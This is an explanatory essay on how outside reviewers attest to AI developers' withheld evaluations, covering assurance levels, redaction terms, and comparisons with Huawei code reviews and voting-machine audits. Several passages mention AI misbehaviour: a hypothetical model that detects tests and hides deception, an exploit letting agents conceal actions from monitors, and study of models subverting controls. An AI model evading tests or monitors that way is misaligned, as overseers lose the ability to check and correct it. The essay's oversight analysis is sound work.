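| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions and some internal information | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
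| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; internal documents, samples of logs, interviews across departments | The auditors reproduced the company's own evaluations and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems in systems they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models, training data and relevant internal messages | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
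| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An accountant's assurance level describes how sure she is about one defined claim, which can be as small as a single number. An AAL covers both confidence and breadth, so a higher level means surer conclusions about more of the company. A reviewer who reran the 200 tasks could give reasonable assurance on the 31%, but her review would still fall well short of AAL-2 because she would know nothing about how the company decides on releases. Conversely, an AAL-1 audit could cover several dangerous abilities and give only limited assurance on each.

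The AALs are also more explicit about dishonesty. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits at the first two levels may catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. They design the top level to withstand a company that is trying to deceive its auditors, and connect it with the checks governments use for arms control treaties. The IAASB counts deliberate misstatements among the errors a reviewer looks for, but reasonable assurance doesn't normally involve unannounced inspections or taking hardware apart.

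Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and higher levels cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with significant investment.

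The accountants' terms, limited and reasonable assurance, suit a single withheld evaluation better than the AALs do, because the reviewer has to name the claim. The AALs are useful to a reader who wants to know how thoroughly anyone has examined the whole company. Both systems use the word "limited", which could cause confusion, so an attestation should state which system it uses.

### "Only limited assurance": the Huawei centre

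The phrase "limited assurance" carried political weight in Britain's confidential review of products from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010 under an arrangement between the company and the government. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed high-level security clearance. They examined the source code and equipment that Huawei supplied for British networks. From 2014 an oversight board reported on the centre every year to the government's National Security Adviser. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

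The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in its *2016 Annual Report* (2016) that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". In its *Annual Report 2018* (2018), the board said it could provide "only limited assurance" that they were.

HCSEC's staff read source code, but phone networks run a *binary*, the machine-readable version that a computer produces from that code. Huawei's process did not produce the same binary each time, so nobody could show that the code HCSEC had checked was what the networks were running. Huawei had also sent the centre only part of the source code. When Huawei analysed four products, it found the same engineering fault in all of them, and by the time of the report only one could be built reliably. Any reviewer of a withheld AI evaluation might face a similar problem, reviewing a model carefully without being able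 to show that it is the one on sale.

HCSEC's oversight board used "limited assurance" to mean that it was no longer sure enough, and people who had never heard of ISAE 3000 could understand the phrase roughly that way. Accountants use the term for a lighter review, which usually concludes that nothing has come to the reviewer's attention to suggest a material problem. The board had not ordered a lighter review, since HCSEC had completed 27 product evaluations in 2017, and it had learned of many problems. Under the IAASB's rules, that would have pointed to a qualified conclusion or a disclaimer.

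The Register's *UK's Huawei handler dials back support for Chinese giant's kit* (2018) treated the change as reduced confidence in equipment that BT, the largest British operator, used widely. The board used the phrase "limited assurance" again in 2019. *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, judged that that year's report strengthened American officials' concerns, although the board did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

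The wording's influence on policy is harder to judge. In January 2020 the UK government decided to keep "high risk vendors" out of the critical parts of telecoms networks and to cap their share elsewhere at 35%. The NCSC still thought it could manage the risk from Huawei's access equipment, which connects customers to the network. It changed its advice in July, after American sanctions restricted Huawei's use of US technology to make chips. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), the NCSC feared that it and HCSEC could no longer provide sufficient assurance for some products. The government then announced that operators would remove Huawei from 5G networks by 2027. The sanctions triggered the ban, not the board's phrase, but the case for it rested partly on doubts that reviewers could still vouch for some products.

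HCSEC also shows that an auditor can give a strong opinion on a narrow claim despite serious problems elsewhere. Every year the accounting firm Ernst & Young used ISAE 3000 to audit whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters. For 2020 it gave positive conclusions on the controls that protected that independence, with four fairly minor exceptions, such as late deliveries of hardware. The audit did not cover the skill of the centre's staff or the quality of their testing. In the same year, the HCSEC Oversight Board reported no overall improvement in Huawei's software engineering. Both findings could be right, but a headline about a clean independent audit would have badly misled the public.

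### Two drafts

The drafts below are for the 200 hacking tasks. The first assumes the reviewer only read the developer's material, and the second assumes she reran the test. Dates and version numbers are invented, and bold marks the words a reader should look for.

> *Limited assurance report on one score*
>
> We examined the developer's statement that Model M, **version 2.1**, solved 62 of the 200 tasks in its hacking evaluation, or 31%. We judged the statement against the developer's **unpublished protocol of 20 April 2026**, which we read in full. We treat an error as material if it would bring the score to **40% or more**.
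>
> Between **8 and 19 June 2026** we regraded **59 transcripts, which we drew at random**, and questioned two members of staff, whom the developer chose. **The developer refused our request for a list of every run of this evaluation**, so we do not know whether it ran the test more than once.
>
> We did less work than a reasonable assurance opinion requires, and our assurance is **substantially lower**. **We did not run the model**, try other prompts or tools, or assess whether the tasks resemble real attacks.
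>
> **Except for** the possible effect of runs we could not see, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the statement is materially wrong. We express **no conclusion on whether the model is dangerous**.
>
> Signed, 22 June 2026

The reviewer found no errors in the 59 transcripts. If ten of the 200 scores had been wrong, she would almost certainly have found at least one, assuming she could recognise it. Even if all ten had been successes scored as failures, the true score would have been 36%, still under the threshold, so grading errors are unlikely to matter much. The refused list matters more, because regrading can't reveal a run the developer withheld, so the conclusion has to include "except for".

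The IAASB also requires the reviewer to ask the developer for a written statement that it has given her all the relevant information it knows of. A developer hiding another run would have to sign a false statement. Some companies that would stay silent about a run would hesitate to do that, though a signed statement would not prove that there was no other run.

> *Reasonable assurance report on two statements*
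>
> We examined two statements about Model M, **version 2.1**. The developer states that the model solved 31% of the 200 tasks in its hacking evaluation, and that the model's ability on these tasks is below 40%. We judged the first against the developer's **unpublished protocol of 20 April 2026**. We judged the second by whether the model could reach 40% with **realistic changes to its tools and time limits**.
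>
> Between **6 July and 28 August 2026** we regraded all 200 transcripts, tested the controls over the transcripts and the grading program, and ran the evaluation again. We then repeated it with more steps and with software that condenses the model's earlier work, which we had tuned on **separate tasks**. **The developer refused us access to its training data. We did not write new tasks** or test any other version.
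>
> **In our opinion**, the first statement is correct in all material respects. Our own run also gave 31%.
>
> **In our opinion**, the second statement is **wrong**. With our changes, the model solved 88 of the 200 tasks, or 44%. We do not know how well it would do on other tasks.
>
> This report **does not apply to any retrained version** of the model.
>
> Signed, 4 September 2026

The second report contains one clean conclusion and one adverse conclusion, which the IAASB permits when a review covers several claims. A single overall verdict would have concealed either the accurate score or the false claim about ability. The developer's refusal to share training data doesn't require an exception, because it has no bearing on whether the model scored 31% or could reach 44%. It would if the developer had also claimed that the model had never seen the tasks. The closing sentence follows Brundage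 and colleagues' recommendation that findings include the conditions under which they lapse.

A reviewer can test wording like this on readers before she signs it. She could show two groups of officials and journalists the same developer announcement, attaching the limited assurance report for one group and a clean reasonable assurance report on the same 31% for the other. She would then ask both groups how likely it is that the developer misreported the score, and whether the reviewer thinks the model is safe. If both groups were equally confident in the score, the words "substantially lower" would not be conveying the difference in assurance. If many people in either group thought the reviewer had called the model safe, she should move the sentence about danger to the top.

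## What the reviewer may publish

In the limited assurance report on the hacking test, the reviewer wrote that the developer had refused to list every run of the evaluation. If the developer can cut sentences before publication, it will probably cut that awkward one first. The confidentiality agreement determines who can make cuts, so the same draft might be published in full, in part or not at all.

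### From approval to editorial control

The strictest terms require the developer to approve the whole text. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers had to get written approval for every publication. The contract terms were themselves confidential, as was anything a tester produced by using an unreleased model. If the reviewer who got 44% on the hacking tasks had signed such a contract and run her test before the model came out, she would have had to keep her result secret until the release, too late to affect the decision to release. OpenAI says that it checks drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. One excerpt ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets.

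METR disclosed at the top of its June 2026 post on testing GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. In a footnote, METR described an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and leave the conclusions about risk alone. METR says that it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The warning was fair, because a communications team's job is to look after the company's image, and it is an odd choice for identifying trade secrets.

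Anthropic had a general veto over METR's review of the company's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's check led METR to reword one minor point and change nothing else. METR wants future agreements to allow redaction but no veto.

Neither case shows a developer suppressing anything. This is only weak evidence that developers don't, because a review that a developer had blocked would not be public. A reviewer may also soften a draft before the developer sees it.

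Under looser terms, the developer may remove passages but can't block the report. The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum would allow redaction only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. When a developer can redact, readers may not learn whether anything was removed. METR and Redwood Research, for example, could not disclose any redactions that OpenAI made to their summary. The Straits Times notes that some earlier evaluations had allowed such disclosure, and that both groups expected more transparency in future.

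METR had closer to full editorial control over the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each redact or anonymise their own non-public information, but none had the right to approve the public report. They received a draft as notice a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information. METR acknowledged that, because it needs good working relationships with companies, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment.

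A reviewer has complete freedom to publish only if it works without the company's involvement. METR labels its tests of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement". No developer had a say in what METR wrote about those models, but METR also saw no withheld protocol.

### The November 2026 agreements

Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI's alignment evaluations, but OpenAI will see the report before release and may request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Non-public information is a far wider category than anything in the open letter, since it covers nearly everything Transluce will see at OpenAI. In return, Transluce can say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

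The other restriction bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, at least one of which it will be able to test. Suppose OpenAI's tests for deception work well on released models, but the internal model detects the tests and avoids deception until they end. The public report would include only the successful results from the released models. This is a serious gap, because readers have the most reason to worry about the newest models. Transluce has not said whether the ban ends once OpenAI releases the model.

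Transluce can take disputes about access and redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings, including those about internal models, so OpenAI's managers can't use redactions to hide a problem from the people above them. Outsiders won't know whether the committee did anything about the problem.

Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls and one on evaluations, internal use and detectability. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. UA.News describes this, roughly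 correctly, as freedom to publish conclusions with limits on the evidence for them.

Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI provides a formal attestation, meaning the company's own confirmation, or Apollo establishes the point independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that her team dropped a test because a model kept failing it, Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm this or look for an old version of the test in the code. If OpenAI declines and Apollo finds no evidence in the code, Apollo can't report what the engineer said, but it can say that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

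The rule is reasonable because one employee may be mistaken or know only part of what happened, and a company should have a chance to correct errors before publication. However, a request for confirmation reveals that someone has talked, and since OpenAI approves the employees whom Apollo may interview, it could often guess who. Apollo could make guessing harder by sending all its requests together at the end.

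### METR's four criteria for redactions

Developers also redact their own reports. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and gave METR the full text. METR judged the removals by four criteria it had first used in its 2025 pilot review.

| Criterion | Question | METR's answer for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much? | Five passages, four marked as intellectual property and one as public safety |
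| Justification | Are the stated reasons right? | Broadly yes. One of the four held no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive, as Anthropic had indicated. The safety label should also have mentioned operational security |
| Balance | Do the removals strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency? | Yes, though Anthropic could have published some of one passage at little cost |
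| Materiality | Do the removals matter to any of METR's disagreements with the report? | The removed information had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

The balance and materiality criteria test different things. A company can have an excellent reason to withhold something crucial to the argument, such as the exact weakness in a safeguard, or a poor reason to withhold something that makes no difference to it. A reviewer who asked only whether a passage was really a trade secret would treat the omission of that weakness as harmless.

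As METR words it, the fourth criterion covers METR's disagreements with the developer, but redactions can matter just as much where the reviewer agrees. If the only good evidence for a reassuring claim has been redacted, readers have to take the reviewer's agreement on trust. METR partly addresses this by marking where redacted or private information informed its opinions.

The criteria also apply only to passages that the developer wrote and then removed, so a developer can avoid them by never writing the passage. Anthropic privately told METR several things that Anthropic's report omits, and METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research contained no specific redactions requested by Anthropic, yet METR still used non-public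 information to review it. A reviewer could fill this gap by listing the private facts that changed her mind and asking the developer to publish each one or explain why not.

### Saying that a redaction matters

The point that METR reworded for Anthropic is a useful example to follow. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, to be very unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR had private information about how the scale and training of the two models differed. Its published review says that, partly because of this information, the changes were plausibly large enough that Opus 4.5's good behaviour gave no strong assurance about Opus 4.6. Readers learn which claim is weaker and why, without learning how much bigger Opus 4.6's training was.

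Suppose the developer of the hacking test removes two paragraphs from the reviewer's report. She could write:

> The developer removed two paragraphs from this section to protect intellectual property. They describe evidence that would lower readers' confidence in the claim that the model's ability is below 40%. We agree that the details are a trade secret.

The reviewer's statement identifies the claim, the direction in which the hidden evidence points, and her view of why it was withheld, without revealing anything about the method. The developer may object that the direction is itself confidential, so she should settle this before she starts work. Being allowed to say that the developer removed something is of little use if she can't also say whom it would have embarrassed.

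The reviewer also needs a routine way to say that nothing important is missing. The *Frontier Risk Report* opens with a redaction summary statement that says this, and METR would have had to qualify it if an important passage had been removed. If a reviewer puts such a statement in every report, regular readers will notice when it is qualified or absent. How much the statement tells them depends on which redactions she considers important enough to mention. METR mentioned only those it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement, and it says that companies removed a number of interesting supporting details that did not meet this standard. Reporting the total number of redactions, including trivial ones, would place almost no burden on a developer and would leave less to the reviewer's judgement.

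### Time to fix a fault before readers hear of it

On 22 September 2026 OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessors, written by Lama Ahmad. OpenAI wants assessors to challenge its assumptions and "reach their own conclusions" about its safeguards. It defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, and expects each claim to come with its assumptions and limits. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that developers would get time to fix the problems found before publication and could request redactions.

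It is sensible to give the developer time to fix a problem before publication when the finding would help an attacker. METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors, and publishing it at once would have been reckless. The two groups published their summary on 22 October, about ten weeks after the exercise ended on 11 August. By then OpenAI had told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the groups had not verified the fixes. In such cases the reviewer should state whether they confirmed the fixes or are relying on the developer's statement.

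Most faults in a capability test are different, because nobody can exploit them. If the reviewer finds that the model can solve 44% of the hacking tasks rather than the 31% the developer reported, a criminal gains very little from reading about it. Delaying publication would mainly help the developer, which could release the model while only the lower, more reassuring figure was public.

The agreement should therefore allow a delay only for findings that someone could misuse, and set a date when the delay ends. People who find security flaws in software often give the maker 90 days before publishing. If the developer plans to release the model sooner, the release date would be a better limit. If the developer fixes the fault by retraining the model, the reviewer also has to say that her results describe the old version and, if she hasn't tested the new one, say that too.

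### When the developer revises its report

A good review gives the developer reasons to change its report, and the review may then criticise sentences that no longer exist. When Anthropic revised its report on Opus 4.6, METR published a review of each version. An appendix to the second review lists each issue that METR had dropped and quotes the sentence from Anthropic's report that had prompted it. METR (2026) did the same with its review of Anthropic's argument about automated research. Publishing both reviews gives Anthropic credit for its revisions and shows readers how much needed correcting.

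METR has a separate label for concerns that it dropped because of something Anthropic told it privately. For example, Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research much less often than earlier models, and METR wanted further analysis of the cause. Anthropic explained it privately, and METR withdrew the concern. Readers can't judge the explanation, but they know that it exists and that METR accepted it.

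Publishing a review early creates a different problem, because the final report may differ from the one reviewed. When both reviews came out, METR expected Anthropic's public report to match the revised one in content but perhaps not in wording, and promised a further review if any change materially affected its opinions. Readers had to wait for the final text to see whether any did. A reviewer can help by publishing a hash of the exact file she reviewed, like the hashes that secure enclaves use, so that anyone can check whether the file on the developer's website is the same.

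The most troubling kind of revision is a change to the claim itself. Suppose the reviewer writes in her draft that the claim "the model's ability is below 40%" is wrong, and the developer of the hacking test reads the draft and deletes that claim from its report. Only "the model solved 31% of the tasks" remains, and she can honestly give that a clean opinion. Anyone who read only the final documents would think she had found nothing wrong. She should report on the claims the developer made when the review began, and note which ones it withdrew.

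### When no review appears

In October 2024 around 40 researchers spent two days in Arlington, Virginia, attacking AI systems that included Meta's Llama. The US standards agency NIST and the company Humane Intelligence ran the exercise, and the participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. The completed report was never published. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had held it back to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST declined to comment.

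The exercise shows that parties other than the developer can stop a report, though it was not a review of a withheld protocol. The government that had organised the work reportedly blocked publication. The public found out only because participants talked to a journalist, which reviewers bound by a strict confidentiality agreement may not be free to do.

Published reviews give a misleading picture when unfavorable ones are withheld. Suppose developers commission 20 reviews, five are unfavorable, and the developers block four of those. The public sees 16 reviews, of which one (6%) is unfavorable, when the true share is 25%. In the pilot that led to the *Frontier Risk Report*, any company could leave silently at any time until it approved the use of its non-public information. The report covers four companies, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth joined and left.

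If readers know that a review began, they can learn something from a missing report. Anthropic let METR say publicly, for as long as the review lasted, that it was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, so readers could at least have noticed if a veto had stopped publication. Transluce has announced the dates of its six weeks at OpenAI, which should end in January 2027. Readers could infer nothing from a missing report that month, but they could infer a good deal by the summer.

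METR publishes a list of its finished model assessments, each marked as a partnership or as work with no company involvement. Of the 15 entries up to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, 12 are partnerships. METR also measured OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but the list has no entry for it, and readers can't tell why from the list. A list of every assessment METR had started, including those that ended early, would be more informative.

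When an announced review fails to appear, the safest assumption is that nobody has checked the developer's claim. The reviewer may have found something bad, but she may also have fallen ill, run out of money or failed to get the developer's code to work. The agreement should at least let her say that the review has ended without a report, and whether that was her decision.

### Terms to disclose in the attestation

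AEF-1's checklist covers some of a reviewer's working conditions. For publication, an attestation should state:

- who had the right to approve, block or delay it, even if they never used that right
- the permitted grounds for redaction, and who had the last word in a dispute
- how many passages the developer removed, which claims they concern, and whether the reviewer objected
- any subject the reviewer could not write about at all, such as unreleased models
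- anything she learned from staff that the developer declined to confirm, described as closely as the agreement allows
- who received a fuller version, and what kind of material it contained
- when she delivered her draft, when the report came out, and the reason for any gap
- whether she verified the developer's fixes
- which version of the developer's report she reviewed, and which claims or criticisms disappeared after the developer saw her draft
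- whether either side could have ended the review without telling the public
- any of these terms that the agreement forbids her to disclose

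## Voting-system source code reviews under nondisclosure agreements

Several American states faced many of the same choices in 2007, when they let computer scientists read the secret source code of voting machines and report on it to the public. Those reviews are better evidence of how confidentiality terms work in practice than the AI reviews, most of which are still under way, because they are finished and the reviewers, vendors and officials have all given their views.

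### Secret code and paid laboratories

In the 2000s a few companies sold most American voting equipment and treated their *source code*, the human-readable form of their software, as a trade secret. Bishop and Wagner (2007) write in *Risks of E-voting* that vendors often claimed confidentiality when asked for an independent review of a certified system. State law could support the vendors. California's Secretary of State, who runs the state's elections, could not release anything that contained trade secrets.

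Officials relied on certification instead. A vendor hired a laboratory, known as an Independent Testing Authority, to test its system against voluntary federal standards. An association of state election directors accredited the laboratories, but the vendors paid for the tests. The laboratories kept their reports confidential, so voters learned only that a system had passed.

The laboratories that tested voting systems for certification missed a great deal. Balzarotti, Banks and colleagues (2008), who attacked two certified systems on behalf of state governments, write that the laboratories mostly checked whether machines worked and whether people could use them, and did no substantial security testing. Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop (2006), in *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter*, examined some of Diebold's code partly because the laboratories had not thoroughly tested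 the scripts that ran on its machines. In January 2007 the New York Times reported that federal officials had barred Ciber, which had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems, from approving new ones because it couldn't show that it was carrying out all the required tests. The officials had barred Ciber the previous summer without telling the public.

Researchers who wanted to avoid the vendors had to find a machine themselves. Feldman, Halderman and Felten got one from a private party. Their paper, *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuVote-TS Voting Machine*, showed that an attacker with one minute's access to the machine could install malicious code. They had signed no agreement that Diebold could use to hold back their findings, but they could study only the model they had been given.

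### California's Top-to-Bottom Review

Debra Bowen became California's Secretary of State in January 2007 and soon ordered a review of the voting systems the state had certified. Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions About Secretary of State Debra Bowen's Top-To-Bottom Review* (2007) describes the terms. She contracted with the University of California, and computer scientists Matt Bishop of Davis and David Wagner of Berkeley recruited the reviewers. Some had studied voting machines before, and the plan also called for security experts who had not, for a fresh look.

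The vendors paid part of the bill but did not choose the reviewers. Bowen's office estimated the cost at about $262,000 for each system, half from the vendor and half from federal funds. The office drew lots in public to decide the order of review. If a vendor refused to take part, Bowen could start withdrawing its certification immediately.

In March, Bowen published draft criteria for comment. They included standards that the law did not require vendors to meet. After interested parties commented, she dropped those and used the 2002 federal standards, which California law already applied. The reviewers would supply a technical evaluation, and Bowen would decide what to do about it.

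The review had four parts. One group read the vendors' manuals and the laboratories' test reports, another read source code, a third, the *red team*, attacked the equipment, and a fourth tested whether disabled voters could use it. Every reviewer, and any county official who wanted to watch, signed a nondisclosure agreement.

Eight people reviewed the source code of the voting system made by Sequoia, whose machines were used in 21 of California's 58 counties. According to *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* (Blaze, Cordero and colleagues, 2007), the reviewers worked in a locked, alarmed room at Berkeley that even the cleaners could not enter. Their computers were not connected to the internet, and they put the drives holding the code in a safe whenever they all left. They started on 31 May, received the code on 7 June and delivered their report on 20 July, when they destroyed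 everything Sequoia had given them.

Blaze and colleagues had six weeks to review more than 800,000 lines of code. They estimate that a trained engineer can inspect about 100 lines an hour, so a full reading would have taken about 8,000 hours, or 1,000 for each reviewer. They therefore picked the parts most likely to affect security and moved on once they had found several faults of one kind in one place. This was a sensible way to test the claim that the system was secure, since an attacker needs only one way in. It also meant that the list of faults was incomplete, as they acknowledged. They would probably have missed a back door hidden by a careful programmer.

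The reviewers also couldn't show that the code they read was the code running in the polling places, because nobody had given them the tools to compile it and compare the result with the software on the machines. Britain's Huawei reviewers later had the same problem.

### What the public saw

Each red team and code team wrote a public report and put the dangerous details in a confidential document. Blaze and colleagues added numbered markers to their public report wherever they relied on proprietary information, such as a file name or line number. The markers refer to an annex that only the state and others with permission could read. Other readers can't look up the evidence, but they can see which sentences have specific evidence behind them.

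Wagner's slides, *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*, describe a password encryption method that Sequoia had invented, which turned "sekret" into "sekretXYZ". Wagner told his audience that X, Y and Z were not the real letters, so they learned that the encryption was worthless but not how to undo it.

The public reports described serious security flaws. All the Sequoia machines appeared to share the same permanent cryptographic keys, so anyone who obtained one machine in any state could extract the keys that protected every California county using the system. A poll worker carrying a results cartridge back to headquarters could change the votes on it. One of Diebold's passwords was "diebold". In all three vendors' systems, an attacker could plant a virus on one voting machine that would spread to the county's central computers and from there to every machine at the next election.

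In *Security Evaluation of the Sequoia Voting System*, Vigna, Kemmerer and colleagues report the results of the red team's four weeks of attacks. Before each election, officials put Sequoia's touchscreen machine into a test mode to check its counting. The red team wrote software that detected this mode, counted correctly until the test ended and then altered votes.

The red team also looked at a 2006 evaluation of the same system that Alameda County had received from a firm called Pacific Design Engineering. That evaluation found some of the same faults, including the constant encryption keys, but still called the system "inherently secure", assuming that the county's procedures and network security would make up for the faults. The red teams did not make this assumption, as Bishop (2007) explains in *Overview of Red Team Reports*. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the criteria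 rather than from what either group found in the machines.

The vendors made the same argument about procedures. Sequoia Voting Systems (2007) replied on 30 July that elections depend on people and processes as well as equipment. Critics called the attacks unrealistic because the red teams had access that a criminal would not have. Blaze (2007), in *California voting systems code review now released*, answered that the code showed the red teams had succeeded because the built-in protections didn't work. He also thought a sophisticated attacker could have found the same faults without the code. The vendors were right that a fault in a machine doesn't by itself mean an election has been stolen, and Blaze and colleagues had said in their report that the practical danger depended on each county's procedures, which they had not examined. But the machines' designers seemed to have assumed that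 the software was sound, so elections relied on locks and seals for protection they weren't designed to provide.

The timetable was poor. Blaze could not answer the critics when the red team reports came out in late July, because his own report was still confidential. Bowen held the public hearing on 30 July and released the code reports on 2 August, and the law required her to decide by 3 August. People who spoke at the hearing had not seen the best evidence, and the reports on the vendors' documents were still unpublished when she decided.

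On 3 August Bowen withdrew approval from the Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia systems and reapproved them with conditions. The digital-rights group EFF reports that she found machines "defective or unacceptable". She generally limited Diebold and Sequoia touchscreens to one per polling place, but set no limit on the number of Hart machines, which seemed somewhat less vulnerable. The California Secretary of State's *Top-to-Bottom Review* page lists revisions to the conditions up to October 2009.

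ES&S did not submit its InkaVote Plus system in time. Bowen withdrew its approval on the same day. Two months later a commercial laboratory spent six days reviewing the code for the state, according to atsec's *InkaVote Plus Source Code Review* (2007). Bowen approved the system with conditions in January 2008.

### Ohio's EVEREST study

That autumn, Ohio's Secretary of State, Jennifer Brunner, commissioned a similar study called EVEREST. It covered systems from ES&S, Hart and Premier, the new name for Diebold's voting business. All the systems had passed certification, and Ohio was already using them.

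Brunner ran two parallel assessments, one by companies and one by academics. MicroSolved (2007), a security company, attacked the equipment from 5 to 16 November and marked its technical findings confidential. The state later released a redacted copy. Teams from Pennsylvania State University, the University of Pennsylvania and WebWise Security, a group from Santa Barbara, worked from 1 October to 7 December. They had both the source code and the machines, and did nearly all the work at their own institutions, according to the Ohio Secretary of State's *EVEREST Evaluation and Validation of Election-Related Equipment Standards and Testing* (2007). Blaze's team in Berkeley had no machines, because California kept them in Sacramento for the red teams. Ohio's arrangement was better for the reviewers, who could test suspicious code the same day they read it, but it put secret material in more places.

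GantNews reports that the academics were subcontractors to SysTest Labs, one of two companies that shared $1.8 million in contracts. SysTest was an accredited laboratory that tested voting systems for vendors, so the academics' findings embarrassed its own industry. Patrick McDaniel of Penn State, who led them, concluded that the systems lacked the basic protections needed for a trustworthy election. Brunner published the results on 14 December, a week after the academics finished, and recommended replacing touchscreen machines with paper ballots that officials would scan centrally.

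Two states had now commissioned reviews of certified equipment, covering four vendors between them, and both reviews found serious faults that certification had missed. The researchers were mostly different, but the second study was not entirely independent of the first because some people, including Blaze and several members of the Santa Barbara red team, worked on both. However, ES&S's main system was new to them, and its faults were just as serious.

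### New Jersey

The reviewers in New Jersey worked for one side in a lawsuit. Voters and activists sued the state in 2004 over its use of Sequoia's AVC Advantage, a machine that produced no paper record for voters to check. In the February 2008 presidential primary, some machines reported inconsistent totals. The clerk of Union County planned to send machines to Ed Felten and Andrew Appel, two computer scientists at Princeton. In March Sequoia wrote to them that this would breach its licence agreement with the county and that it had hired lawyers to stop any unauthorised analysis. The county dropped the plan.

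The lawsuit gave Appel the access that Union County couldn't. In June, Judge Linda Feinberg ordered Sequoia to give its source code to Appel, the plaintiffs' expert, and his team. Her order let them publish a report 30 days after they delivered it to the court. They delivered it on 2 September, but on 24 September, after Sequoia objected, she ordered them not to publish it. The report came out on 17 October with some passages removed. Appel's team had found that someone could replace a chip and install vote-stealing software in about seven minutes.

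The Daily Princetonian's *Appel '81 sanctioned for violations of court order* (December 2008) reports that a judge found Appel had broken the protective order twice and told him to apologise and pay legal fees. He had shared the report's contents with plaintiffs in a Louisiana case on 16 October, one day before the New Jersey court released it, and had discussed it with Felten, a Princeton colleague. Sequoia said that both were premature disclosures. In the newspaper's *Appel '81 accused of violating order* (January 2009), Appel denied this, saying that his comments in Louisiana overlapped with what he had said in public more than a year before and that asking Felten to review the report was not a violation. The December article describes the breaches as the court's ruling, but the January article describes them as Sequoia's accusation, so the exact status of the finding is unclear from the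 newspaper.

Whichever account is right, the order was vague about whether a reviewer may repeat opinions she held before she saw the secret material, and about whether she may ask a colleague to check her draft. Any reviewer will face both questions, and a developer and a reviewer can settle each in one sentence.

### Georgia

Georgia introduced Dominion's ImageCast X across the state in 2020. Voters make their choices on a touchscreen, which prints a ballot with a text summary and a QR code. The scanner counts the QR code, which voters can't read.

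Voters and an activist group were already suing Georgia over its older voting machines. Judge Amy Totenberg, who heard the case, let their expert, Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan, test one of the new machines. He and Drew Springall of Auburn University spent twelve weeks on it and finished their report on 1 July 2021. They found that an attacker could change the votes in the QR code printed on the ballot. An attacker could also install malicious software, either in a few minutes at the machine or from the county's central election computer, which would spread it to many machines at once. Totenberg sealed the report.

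Halderman argued that officials in other states that used the machine needed to know about its vulnerabilities. In early 2022 Totenberg let him share the report with CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. On 3 June CISA published an advisory that listed nine vulnerabilities and recommended countermeasures. The agency said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the vulnerabilities in an election. The report remained sealed.

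Dominion asked MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, for a second opinion. In July 2022 MITRE concluded that the attacks were "operationally infeasible". It considered six attacks and judged that five could each affect only one device at a time and too few votes to matter. The sixth could spread, but an attacker would need access to equipment and software that election officials control.

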